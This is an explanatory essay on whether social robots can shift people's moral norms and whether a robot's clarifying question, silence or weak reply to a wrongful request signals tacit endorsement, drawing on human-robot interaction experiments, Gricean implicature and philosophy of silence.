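# Social robots' moral influence on people, and whether not refusing a wrongful request signals endorsement

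## Social robots, moral norms and the two questions

A social robot has a body and interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. Such robots greet shoppers, tutor children and keep older people company. Researchers in human-robot interaction have asked whether these robots affect people's sense of right and wrong. Much of their work concerns what happens when somebody asks a robot to do something it should not do.

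Suppose an employee who is cross with a colleague asks the office robot to throw the colleague's notebook in the bin. Two notebooks are on the desk, so the robot asks whether the employee means the red one or the green one. The employee then leaves to answer a phone, and nobody touches either notebook.

The robot did no damage, but it didn't refuse the request either. One question is whether the exchange leaves the employee, or someone at the next desk who overheard it, finding it a little more acceptable to throw out other people's things, or readier to do so. That would be moral influence, which is a change in a person's moral judgement or moral conduct that a robot causes by what it is, says or does. The other question is whether not refusing counts as approval. Tacit endorsement is approval that nobody states but that others infer, rightly or wrongly, from a response or from the lack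 of one. People can infer endorsement without being morally influenced. For example, the person at the next desk may conclude that the robot approved of throwing out the notebook, and still think that doing so is as bad as they did before.

A robot may seem to approve of a wrong even when nobody has asked it for anything. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, if a robot witnesses a sexist remark and responds weakly or stays silent, people may take this as a sign that the remark was not serious, or as "tacit approval". The column adds that a robot that responds with care might make clear that the remark matters.

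### What makes a robot social

According to *Social Robots and Society*, researchers who define "robot" at all usually settle on something like a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators, such as motors, that let it respond. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) found no agreed definition of a social robot, but a few traits recur, namely a body, at least some autonomy, and interactions with people that observers see as social. Of these, autonomy is the one in dispute. *How many facets does a “social robot” have?* (Sarrica, Brondi and Fortunati, 2020) compared scientific and popular definitions and found that both describe robots as interacting with people but attribute different degrees of autonomy to them. Studies of moral influence can conveniently leave autonomy out of the definition, because a person who hears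 a robot speak usually cannot tell whether software chose the words or an experimenter scripted them.

According to the model in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), having a body makes a robot inherently different from other computing technology, and people do not always act towards robots as they act towards one another. Findings about chatbots or human colleagues are therefore at best suggestive about robots.

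Researchers have used the robots Pepper, Nao and Furhat. Pepper, from SoftBank Robotics, is a humanoid 122 centimetres tall that speaks clearly and gestures with its arms. In April 2020 a German supermarket placed one at the checkout to remind shoppers of the pandemic hygiene rules. Nao, from the same company, is a smaller humanoid, 58 centimetres tall. Furhat is a tabletop head with an animated face projected onto a mask from inside. It can look at people and talk to them, but it has no arms. Differences like these affect what a viewer thinks the robot could do. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) chose knocking over a computer as the wrongful act for an experiment with Pepper, partly because a naive observer would believe Pepper could do it.

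### What a moral norm is

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. The demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand that others do so, so it is only a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because people also demand it of each other.

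A moral norm is a shared rule about what is right or wrong to do, and a norm-violating request is a request or command to do something that a moral norm forbids. The line between moral norms and etiquette is blurry, but research tends to study them separately. *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) reviewed 69 studies of robots and social norms, such as keeping a polite distance, and left out papers mainly about morality. People's dislike of a robot that stands too close has little bearing on whether a robot can change their view of theft.

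Norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and his colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Norms also come in degrees. English has terms for different strengths of prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. Malle and colleagues suggest representing these degrees as a number from 0 for a prohibited act, through 0.5 for an optional one, to 1 for a required one. A robot could therefore weaken a norm slightly in one setting without abolishing it anywhere. This idea fits the main measure in experiments on judgement, perceived permissibility, which is a person's rating of how acceptable an act is, often from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

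### What the robot can answer

The office robot had options besides asking which notebook. A refusal makes clear the robot will not do what somebody asked. A non-refusal is any response that does not decline the request.

| Response | What the office robot might do or say | Declines the request? | Says the act is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Puts the notebook in the bin | No | No |
| Clarification request | "The red one or the green one?" | No | No |
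| Silence | Carries on with its work | No | No |
| Vague remark | "It has been a long week for everyone." | No | No |
| Capacity excuse | "My arm can't lift that." | Yes | No |
| Reasoned refusal | "I won't. It's hers, and she needs it." | Yes | Yes |

Silence counts as a non-refusal because the employee cannot tell whether the robot is unwilling or has a faulty microphone. This is so even though a silent robot that carries on working has left the notebook alone.

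A capacity excuse is a refusal that cites only inability. It stops the act but does not mention the norm, so the employee could reasonably look for a more capable robot. A robot can use the word "cannot" in either a capacity excuse or a reasoned refusal. In an example from *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), a robot replies that it "cannot" punch a student "because it is forbidden", which is a reasoned refusal. Without a stated reason, "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" could be either.

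In the same example, the robot asks which of two students the speaker means before it refuses. Such a question, called a clarification request, asks which of several possible meanings the speaker intended. It is a non-refusal even when a refusal comes a moment later. Researchers have given clarification requests special attention because robot dialogue systems typically produced them automatically, as soon as the software detected an ambiguity and before it checked whether the act was permissible. They worry that the question carries an implicature, meaning something a hearer may infer beyond an utterance's literal meaning by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Here, the hearer may infer that the robot is willing to punch somebody.

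Refusals also vary in force, from a mild "I'd rather not" to a rebuke. In *Agency and Influence*, a doctoral thesis on moral communication by robots, Jackson (2022) argues that robots with any capacity for moral reasoning should not follow immoral commands, and that their replies should be neither too harsh nor too soft for the offence. Proportionality is the match between the harshness of a response and the severity of the violation. One reason harshness matters is that it can provoke reactance, which is resistance to a message that a person feels threatens their freedom. People sometimes show reactance by doing the opposite of what the message urged.

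### Judgement, conduct and lasting change

A robot's moral influence may be limited to a person's judgement of one act in one setting. For example, the employee rates binning that notebook, in that office, at 3 out of 7, but would have rated it at 2 without the robot. Influence on conduct in that setting means that the employee bins the notebook, or looks on while somebody else does, and would not have done so without the robot. A lasting change in a norm would still be there weeks later, in other rooms, with the robot gone. It would also have to spread beyond one person, because a norm, as Malle and his colleagues define it, exists only as long as enough people follow it and demand it of each other.

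Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A rating can rise because the person has learned something about the situation, not because any rule has loosened. Jackson and Williams raise this possibility about their own experiment, since someone who hears a robot ask which computer to knock over might infer that the computers are unimportant. A higher rating also doesn't guarantee an act, because people leave undone many things they consider acceptable. People also go along with things they still think are wrong, so compliance doesn't show that their judgment has changed. In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams say that their findings rest on survey answers alone, and they leave open whether a robot's influence lasts after people leave the room. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report lasting changes from chatbots in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human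 moral values*, but a chatbot has no body and doesn't share a room with anyone.

What people conclude about the robot is separate from all of these, so Jackson and Williams asked their participants two questions: whether the robot would believe the act was permissible, and whether they themselves believed it would be permissible for the robot to do it. A high score on the first question bears on tacit endorsement, but only the second question bears on moral influence.

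### How to read the numbers

Many of the experiments use the same design and the same two statistics, which can be explained with an invented example. Suppose that in a pretest, 64 people see a picture of the office and rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be for the robot to throw away the colleague's notebook. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups of 32. One group watches a video in which someone tells the robot to throw away the notebook and the robot asks which one. The control group watches a video in which someone tells the robot to fetch the notebook and the robot asks which one. In the posttest, everybody answers the original question again.

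In the group that saw the wrongful request, the average rating rises from 2.0 to 3.1, a gain of 1.1 points. In the control group, it rises from 2.0 to 2.2, a gain of 0.2. Some of the larger gain might come from answering the same question twice, or from hearing a robot ask anything at all. The control group's gain measures those effects, and subtracting it from the larger gain leaves 0.9 points.

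Whether a difference of 0.9 is large depends on how widely individuals differ. If the gains have a standard deviation (the typical distance of individual scores from the average) of 1.2, the standardised effect size, called Cohen's d, is 0.9 divided by 1.2, or 0.75. A randomly chosen person from the group that saw the wrongful request would then show a larger gain than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* rightly treats these benchmarks as arbitrary, since an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal.

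The effect size is an estimate, so researchers often give a 95% credible interval with it. This is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions of the analysis. Here the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.2, which is wide.

A Bayes factor answers a different question, namely whether there is an effect at all. It is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With the usual default assumptions the invented figures give a Bayes factor of about 10: the data are ten times more probable if the two videos differ in their effect than if they do not. A value of 1 would favour neither hypothesis, and a value of 0.1 would favour "no difference" ten to one. As van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, set it out, the arithmetic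 of belief is a single multiplication:

odds before the data × Bayes factor = odds after the data

A Bayes factor of 10 multiplies a reader's prior odds by 10. A reader who thought an effect as likely as not moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%, while a sceptic who started at 10 to 1 against ends at even odds. Researchers often misread a Bayes factor of 10 as meaning that the hypothesis is ten times likelier to be true than false. Wong and colleagues (2022), who studied 73 psychology publications and surveyed 108 researchers, ranked this among the most worrying mistakes in the use of the statistic.

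Verbal labels for Bayes factors also deserve some caution, because they vary between schemes. Under the scheme in *baymedr*, a paper on statistical software, values between 20 and 150 are "strong". Jackson and Williams follow a scheme in which anything above 100 is "decisive", so a value of 120 could be given either label.

Even a large Bayes factor cannot make up for a flawed design. In the invented experiment, the two videos differ in what the person says as well as in what the robot says. Hearing a colleague casually order the notebook into the bin may have changed the ratings by itself, and the statistics would look exactly the same if the robot's question had added nothing.

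### The kinds of evidence

Experiments with written dialogues or short videos let researchers change a single line of a robot's speech and measure the effect on people's judgements, but the participants never meet the robot. Experiments on cheating, urging and group pressure reveal more about behaviour because they can record what people do. Other experiments use the same wrongful request and vary the wording of the refusal. Interviews and judgement studies show what people expect of a robot and how they would blame it, but people may behave differently beside one. The newest evidence concerns language models, which now generate the words for many assistants and some robots. Researchers can use these systems to study replies that no experimenter wrote, though usually without a physical robot.

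## Theories of why a robot could influence human morality

The most developed argument that robots can change people's morals comes from Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, the computer scientists who ran the experiment with Pepper. In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams reason roughly as follows:

1. Moral norms are malleable. A community keeps a norm alive by following it, passing it on and enforcing it.
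2. The technologies that people routinely use also help to shape norms.
3. People perceive talking robots as social and moral agents, that is, as members of the social world who can do right or wrong.
4. Talking robots therefore influence norms as members of the community do. A robot that seems willing to break a norm weakens it, much as a person would by breaking it or condoning the breach.

They call the idea that people see robots this way the "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis.

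The claims about malleable norms, technology and perception are all empirical. Jackson and Williams treat it as well established in psychology that morals are malleable. The effect of technology is harder to isolate, because technologies and norms tend to change together. To support the claim about perception, they cite studies in which people blame robots much as they blame each other, and expect a talking robot to be more aware of social conventions than a mute one.

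Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. People also see strangers and known swindlers as social and moral agents, without adjusting their sense of right and wrong to match. And since a norm depends on the community's support, a robot's behaviour counts as support only if people treat the robot as a member. People sometimes regard robots as members of their own group, which is some evidence that they can. But Jackson and Williams only "posit" that this gives robots a special influence on morality, and they ran their experiments to test it.

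### What people take a robot to be

Theorists disagree about what people think they are talking to when they talk to a robot. This matters for tacit endorsement because approval must come from someone. Suppose an office robot responds to a wrongful request by asking "The red one or the green one?", and a coworker who overhears takes the question as approval. The coworker could attribute that approval to the robot itself, to a character the robot plays, or to the company that made it.

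Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people respond to computers and other interactive devices as they do to people, automatically and unconsciously. Researchers call this view "computers as social actors". Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe an experiment that supports it. A computer taught people facts, using a male voice for half the people and a female voice for the rest. Afterwards, those who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. According to Jackson, people also apply rules of politeness to computers while knowing that computers have no feelings or motives. On this view, if a robot seems to approve of a wrongful request, people attribute the approval to the robot itself and react as they would to a colleague, without thinking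 about who wrote the software.

However, an automatic response should not vary as much as this one does. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of the young participants in one laboratory study returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% of people greeted by a robotic wheelchair in another study. The same person's response can also change. When a robot said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, she raised her glass and answered in English. But she also turned to her companion and spoke Danish in front of the robot, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

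*The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), by Peter Kahn and colleagues, suggests that robots with personalities may belong to a new basic category of being. A later study by Kahn's group shows why someone might think so. Ninety children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said Robovie had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit to either answer. One called it "half living, half not". Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether children really mean such things or are only pretending.

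If robots are a new kind of being, the approval still belongs to the robot, but nobody can infer how much it influences people from how much a colleague's approval does. It might influence them more, less, or only on some subjects. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test with data on moral influence, because almost any result would fit it.

Clark and Fischer explain the children's answers differently. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People can think of the robot as a machine, as a prop, or as the character the prop depicts. The name "Robovie" can refer to any of these, so a child can say without contradiction that Robovie (the character) has feelings and that somebody can sell Robovie (the machine). Talking to the character involves some pretence, and not everyone is willing to pretend. This would explain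 why some people don't return a robot's greeting, and how the woman with the glass could switch so quickly.

Depiction theory suggests two possible sources of approval. The character seems willing to throw out the notebook, but people also assume that somebody is responsible for the character. Clark and Fischer compare the robot to a server in a bakery. If she insults a customer, the customer blames her but holds the bakery legally responsible. A pupil may likewise blame a robot tutor for a mistake but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. The person at the next desk might therefore conclude that the manufacturer, or the employer who bought the robot, sees nothing wrong with throwing out a colleague's notebook. In an office, that could matter more than the robot's opinion. But the people who control a robot are usually out of sight, so they are harder to identify than the person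 working a puppet.

Critics of depiction theory reply that people often attribute personality and moral capacities to the robot in front of them and show little sign of separating the machine from a character. They also distinguish what robots are from what people take them to be, since a robot could be only a depiction even if most people treat it as an agent in its own right.

Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, define a social agent as any agent capable of social action. To count as an agent, something must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without a prompt, and learn from its interactions. A social action is one that threatens or affirms somebody's "face", a term from politeness theory for the public self-image that people want to protect. Face includes wanting others to approve of one's wishes, and wanting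 to be free from imposition. In his thesis, Jackson gives the standard formula for how threatening an act is:

W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in that culture and situation. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why the same refusal is a bigger threat to a boss than to a friend. A robot threatens the requester's face by refusing a request and affirms it by accepting, partly because accepting treats what the person wants as acceptable.

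In this theory, whether a robot is an agent depends on what the observer knows about it. Jackson's example is Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks over several months. It steered itself, but a human operator chose its destinations and picked its lines from a set of scripts. To someone ordering a snack, Snackbot is a social agent. Someone who knows about the operator sees a larger system in which the operator is the agent, and a developer who looks only at the robot's algorithms sees no agent. If Snackbot asked "The red one or the green one?", the person ordering would attribute the approval implied by the question to the robot, while someone who knew about the operator would attribute it to the operator. The developer would see no approval in the software.

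This theory is mainly a definition of "social agent" that Jackson and Williams designed to fit how their field already used the term. Researchers can use it to determine whether to call a robot a social agent, but not whether the robot's approval changes anybody's mind.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues compare the new-category, depiction and social agency theories and conclude that all three predict that talking robots have unique persuasive power. This seems too strong for depiction theory. Audiences watch film villains approve of murder without coming to approve of it themselves. A depicted character would probably need something more, such as the backing of a respected institution, to change people's norms.

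### Power and roles

Another way to explain a robot's influence is to ask what power it has over people. Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that power could tie together many scattered findings in the field. Hou and colleagues reviewed research on robots and power, including work on related ideas such as authority, dominance and status. They draw on a classification by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. Hanson and colleagues list five kinds of power from this work that robots can have, which the office robot can illustrate:

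| Kind of power | Why people go along | How the office robot might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | They accept its right to direct them | Management has put it in charge of clearing desks |
| Reward | It can give them something they want | It decides whose parcels to deliver first |
| Coercive | It can punish them | It reports untidy desks to the manager |
| Referent | They like it or identify with it | Staff think of it as one of the team |
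| Expert | They think it knows better | Staff assume it knows which papers are rubbish |

These kinds of power would affect judgement and conduct differently. An employee who fears a bad report might throw out the notebook and still think it wrong. One who thinks the robot knows which papers are rubbish might decide that throwing out this notebook is fine, without changing their general view of how to treat other people's property. Referent power seems the most likely to change a norm, because people often pick up the standards of those they identify with.

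A robot's power may also come from the people or institutions associated with it. *Authoritative Robots* points out that researchers usually give a robot authority by introducing it as an experimenter or linking it to a human authority. In one case, they used an android that looked like a famous professor. If people obey such a robot, they do so partly because of the university's or the professor's authority.

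Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen start from Confucian role ethics, which holds that people's duties come from their roles, such as parent, friend or colleague, and that people should help each other become better. They see robots as part of a moral ecosystem, the network of relationships through which people learn and maintain norms. Hanson and colleagues draw on this work to argue that a robot that responds well to wrongdoing can strengthen the moral ecosystem, while one that responds badly may condone the wrong. Wen and colleagues compared refusals that cite the violated norm with refusals that cite the robot's role, such as "If I obeyed, I would not be a good teammate."

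A robot can have a role without having a mind, so this view avoids much of the dispute about what robots are. But it is mostly about how robots should behave. It gives designers a reason to care about a robot's answers even if those answers rarely change anyone's morals, and it doesn't predict how often they will.

### The view that robots are only tools

Some scholars think it is a mistake to describe robots as agents. Neil Richards and William Smart warn against the "android fallacy", the habit of crediting robots with free will or mental states because of how they look and act. They think the law should treat robots as what they are rather than what they seem to be. If everybody did the same, the office robot's question would express no more approval than a printer's prompt to choose a paper tray. Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, replies that the public will treat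 robots as lifelike anyway, so the law should take account of that.

Jackson and Williams's argument depends only on the claim that people respond to robots as if they were agents. They don't claim that today's robots have feelings, and they say these robots are not agents from a developer's point of view, so they could accept much of the tool view.

A bigger problem for these theories is that people often don't treat robots as they treat people. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building began with a greeting. The others went straight to their questions and, according to Clark and Fischer, used the robot like an "information kiosk". Moral expectations differ too. Jackson cites research in which people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save many, and blamed robots more when they did not.

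In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams acknowledge that people see robots as a different kind of moral agent from humans. They also say that their experiments on clarification requests had no human comparison, so they don't know whether a person asking the same question would have had more or less influence than the robot. Without that comparison, the claim that a robot affects norms "in much the same way" as a human community member is a guess.

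### Real and perceived agency

In the same paper, Jackson and Williams argue that a robot can influence people's morals whether or not it is really an agent, as long as people perceive it as one. They are right that real agency isn't needed, because a robot can affect a listener only through what the listener sees, hears and believes. Two robots that look and sound exactly alike will have the same effect on a listener who knows nothing else about them, even if one is conscious and a hidden operator controls the other. Experimenters rely on this when they control a robot from the next room. Real agency matters more for other questions, such as whether a robot deserves blame.

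It is less clear that people need to perceive any agency at all. Jackson and Williams suggest that if self-driving cars all kept the same distance from the car in front, human drivers might start to do so too, even though the cars would not be socialising with anyone. Similarly, if people learned from Pepper's question only that the computers were unimportant, a "scrap" label on each one would have had the same effect.

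To show that perceived agency makes a difference, researchers could have a robot, a loudspeaker and a person say the same words, measure how much agency people attributed to each, and check whether this explained the differences in influence. The 2019 experiment did not do this. Participants were asked what the robot "would believe", which assumed that it had beliefs, and the scale had no option for people who thought it had none.

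If a robot's influence depends on perceived agency, reminding people that it is a machine could weaken that influence, but *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough. The paper uses the standard of informed consent from medicine and research, which requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to choose freely. It argues that social robots interfere with both. Robots display friendliness and attention that they don't have, and their faces and movements can trigger people's social instincts even when people know they are machines. People may also trust a robot as they would a computer while feeling obliged to it as they would to another person. In one study the paper cites, people spent nearly 30% longer helping a robot that used scripts matched to their cultural backgrounds.

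Depiction theory also implies that people can feel for a character while knowing that it is only a depiction. Clark and Fischer describe a study in which 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*. About 20% cried, although they presumably knew they were watching actors. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote online about how much they cared for it, and 75% of their posts also contained words like "battery" or "computer".

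Berzuk and colleagues also describe how robots could weaken morality without approving of anything wrong. They draw on the legal scholar Ian Kerr, who argued that communities maintain their norms through their members' repeated decisions to follow them. If a machine quietly steers those decisions, people make fewer of them for themselves, which could weaken those norms even if the machine always steers people towards the right act.

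*Knowledge Isn't Power* is a theoretical paper with no new data, and most of its examples concern obedience, trust and the sharing of secrets, not judgements of right and wrong. One example also suggests that robots' social influence does not fully explain why people obey them. Experimenters told people that they could stop a tedious task whenever they liked, but when people tried to stop, a robot urged them to go on, and nearly half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they believed the robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so knowing that it was a machine gave them a reason to comply.

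## How not refusing can be taken as approval

In a short workshop paper, Williams (2018) raised the worry that a robot can seem willing to do wrong when it asks for clarification. Jackson and Williams later explained the effect with an example in which a person tells a robot to punch "the student". Two students are in view, so the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" The person says Alice, and the robot replies that it cannot punch Alice because doing so is forbidden.

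Jackson and Williams draw on Paul Grice, the philosopher who introduced the idea of implicature, to explain why the robot seems willing to punch someone even though it was never going to.

### A question whose answer cannot matter

Grice thought of conversation as a joint activity in which people expect each other to contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle. It covers several more specific maxims, including quantity, which means speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, and relation, which means they should be relevant. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have in mind that would make it cooperative. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, gives the example of someone who is asked whether there is ketchup on a distant table and answers,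 "There is mayo." Taken literally, this doesn't answer the question, but it makes sense if there is no ketchup, so the hearer concludes that there is none.

A hearer can treat the robot's question in the same way:

1. The robot asked which student the person meant.
2. A cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant to the next step and needed for it.
3. The next step is either to punch a student or to refuse.
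4. If the robot would refuse whatever the answer, the answer is irrelevant to the next step (which breaks the maxim of relation), and the robot has asked for more information than the exchange needs (which breaks the maxim of quantity).
5. So if the robot is cooperative, the answer must make a difference, and there is at least one student the robot would punch.

The possibilities are few enough to list:

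| Whom the robot would punch | If the answer is "Alice" | If the answer is "Bob" | Does the answer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Only Alice | Punches Alice | Refuses | Yes |
| Only Bob | Refuses | Punches Bob | Yes |
| Either of them | Punches Alice | Punches Bob | Yes |

The question rules out "nobody" as an answer to whom the robot would punch. When the robot then refuses to punch Alice, it also rules out "only Alice" and "either of them". Jackson and Williams conclude that the refusal does not negate the implied willingness to punch Bob. Strictly, the refusal strengthens that implication, because until then the hearer knew only that the robot would punch someone, and now Bob is the only candidate left.

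Few hearers would follow the logic that far. Grice held that speakers can cancel an implicature, and the words "because it is forbidden" partly cancel this one. A rule against punching people would cover Bob too, so the hearer would have to go back to "nobody" and accept that the question was pointless. But the rule might apply only to Alice. Saying "I won't punch anyone" would remove that ambiguity.

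The derivation also depends on the answer being useful only for deciding whom to punch. But someone who overhears a threat might ask "Which student?" in order to warn her. Jackson and Williams (2019) say only that a clarification request "typically" conveys willingness to accept at least one interpretation of the command. They also suggest that a question such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" could instead draw attention to the norm.

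Another assumption is that the robot has already considered whether punching is wrong, as a person would have done at once. The robots that worried Jackson and Williams asked for clarification first and checked permissibility afterwards, so the table lacks a row for a robot that has not considered the question yet. A hearer who knew how the software worked would infer nothing about the robot's willingness. Jackson and Williams think people don't allow for this, because they assume that robots know what their own words imply.

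A robot that asks a clarifying question implies that it would carry out some version of the request. Often this is harmless because it is true. If somebody tells an office robot to throw out the papers and it asks, "The ones on the desk or the ones in the recycling tray?", it implies that it would throw out at least one of the piles, which is what it should do. The implication is misleading only when every version of the act is wrong.

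Even then, the question implies only that the robot is willing, which falls short of approval. A mercenary may be willing to fight for a cause he despises. To get from "it would punch a student" to "it sees nothing wrong with punching a student", the hearer has to assume that the robot does only what it finds acceptable. People readily assume this of a colleague, but it is a less obvious assumption to make about a machine built to follow orders.

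### When silence counts as assent

The derivation doesn't apply to a robot that says nothing, because it hasn't asked a pointless question. Philosophers have argued separately about when silence counts as assent.

In *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, Pettit (2018) restates his argument from *Enfranchising Silence* (1994) that where law and custom protect people who speak out, others can presume that someone who says nothing is content with how things are. Without that protection, the silence could just as well come from fear, and the silent person becomes "a passive canvas" onto which powerful people can project whatever suits them. Pettit gives the example of North Korea, where the authorities can present the population's silence as acquiescence or even adulation. A ruler who merely happens to be tolerant doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can be sure that the people who stay quiet trust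 the tolerance to last.

Sanford Goldberg makes a broader claim in *Conversational Pressure* (2020). As Klieber reconstructs it, anyone in a cooperative conversation may presume by default that a listener who stays silent after an assertion has not rejected it. Silent disagreement would mislead the others, so people who disagree are under some pressure to say so. The presumption lapses if the exchange is not really a conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. It also lapses if the listener has a stronger reason to keep quiet, for instance because objecting would be dangerous or rude, or the subject is too trivial. Unlike Pettit, who treats silence under free speech as a speech act in its own right, Goldberg holds that silent people need not mean anything by their silence, as long as they should expect others to take it as acceptance. His account is therefore easier to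 apply to a robot, which may not mean anything by what it does.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects the default presumption of acceptance altogether. People hold back objections so that others will listen when they do object, as parents do with teenagers. They may also lack the standing to object safely, be shy, be distracted by thoughts of a sick relative, or come from a culture in which silence can express disagreement as well as agreement. Lackey argues that such reasons are too common to treat as exceptions. Because they are also hard for others to see, Lackey finds it doubtful that anyone can infer anything from silence in general. Goldberg replies in *Silence Misinterpreted* that the default helps to explain what is wrong with oppression, because presuming acceptance leads people to misread the silence of those who dare not speak.

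Silence can also express disapproval. In one of Klieber's examples, someone tells their partner after a fight that they will get through it because they love each other, and the partner looks at them and says nothing. Tanesini (2017) argues in *Eloquent Silences* that deliberate silence usually signals that something has gone wrong in the conversation, whereas carrying on as normal without remarking on an objectionable claim signals assent. On this view, a robot that responds to a wrongful request by asking "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" signals assent more strongly than one that stays silent, because it treats the request as ordinary.

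Most of this debate concerns silence after an assertion, whereas the robot has received a request. Tanesini points out that a congregation's silence at a wedding counts as assent because the minister has just told people to speak up if they object. A robot that is told to "punch the student" and neither answers nor moves has not complied. Silence should therefore suggest approval more readily when a robot witnesses a remark or somebody else's act, since accepting either would look the same as doing nothing.

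### Whether a robot meets the conditions

Despite their disagreements, these accounts suggest that silence is good evidence of assent only if the hearer understood, was free to object, could expect others to listen, and had no better reason than agreement to stay quiet.

A silent robot may not have heard a wrongful request, or may have recognised the words without registering that they describe a wrong. An observer usually can't tell, which is a strong objection to reading anything into the silence. The objection is weaker when the robot asks a question, because a robot that asks "Alice or Bob?" has evidently processed the request and matched it to two people. It may still not recognise that punching is wrong, and an observer who thinks so might see it as ignorant, like a small child who helps with a prank.

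A robot has no reprisals to fear for objecting, but it can object only if its designers gave it the means. A robot without them resembles a gagged person, whose silence Tanesini does not count as communication. Defenders of the inference from silence to approval can reply that people cannot see that the robot lacks the means to object. Someone who hears a robot ask a fluent question about Alice and Bob will probably suppose that it could also have said no.

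If Pettit is right, designers who build in refusals for some wrongs also make the robot's silence about all the others more telling. Suppose the office robot refuses on Monday to shred a contract, and on Tuesday says nothing while an employee throws out a colleague's notebook. People now know that it can object, so its silence looks like a judgement that throwing out the notebook is less serious.

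A speaker's status affects whether they can expect others to listen. Lackey cites an experiment by Kevin Munger (2017), in which automated Twitter accounts objected to racist harassment. Munger varied whether each account seemed to belong to a white or a black man, and how many followers it had. Harassers significantly reduced their use of racist slurs after a rebuke from an apparently white man with many followers. An observer is unlikely to think a robot is keeping quiet because it expects to be ignored. But its manufacturer might keep it quiet for that reason, since people would soon ignore a robot that objected to everything.

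Most of the good reasons a person might have for staying quiet, such as tiredness, shyness or worry about a sick relative, do not apply to robots. But a robot may be silent because it is on standby, waiting for someone to say its name, or following an instruction not to interrupt. These reasons are as hard to see as a colleague's private worries.

A robot's silence is poor evidence of agreement, mainly because observers can seldom tell whether it understood the request and could have objected. A clarifying question is better evidence of both.

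### A weak response to sexism

The warning about sexist remarks comes from Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. They argue that a machine's having a body encourages people to trust it and comply with it, while its ability to talk makes it seem humanlike and intelligent. People are therefore likely to trust a talking robot more than it deserves, both morally and technically.

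People may take a robot's weak response to a sexist remark, or its silence, as a sign that the remark was not serious, in which case their own moral judgement has changed. They may instead conclude that the robot tacitly approves, and then they may think much less of the robot without finding the remark any more acceptable.

A weak response could do more harm than silence. Suppose a colleague makes a sexist joke in a meeting and the robot says, "Let's keep things friendly." If the robot had stayed silent, people could have assumed that it didn't hear the joke, didn't notice a problem or wasn't able to object. The reply rules out those explanations, so people may infer from its mildness that the joke was only a minor offence.

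Williams and colleagues use this to illustrate a risk. They give no data on responses to sexism, and the experiment they cite is the one with Pepper and the computers. They also recommend that robots sometimes profess ignorance of a topic or explain that they were not programmed to discuss it, but a robot that answered a sexist joke with "I'm not programmed to talk about that" would be giving the kind of weak response they worry about.

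### Four claims about endorsement

Someone who says that a robot's response "counts as endorsement" could be making any of these claims:

1. The robot approves of the act.
2. The robot's response implies approval.
3. Observers infer approval.
4. The robot or its maker is answerable for that inference.

If robots have no attitudes, the robot does not approve of anything, because approval is an attitude.

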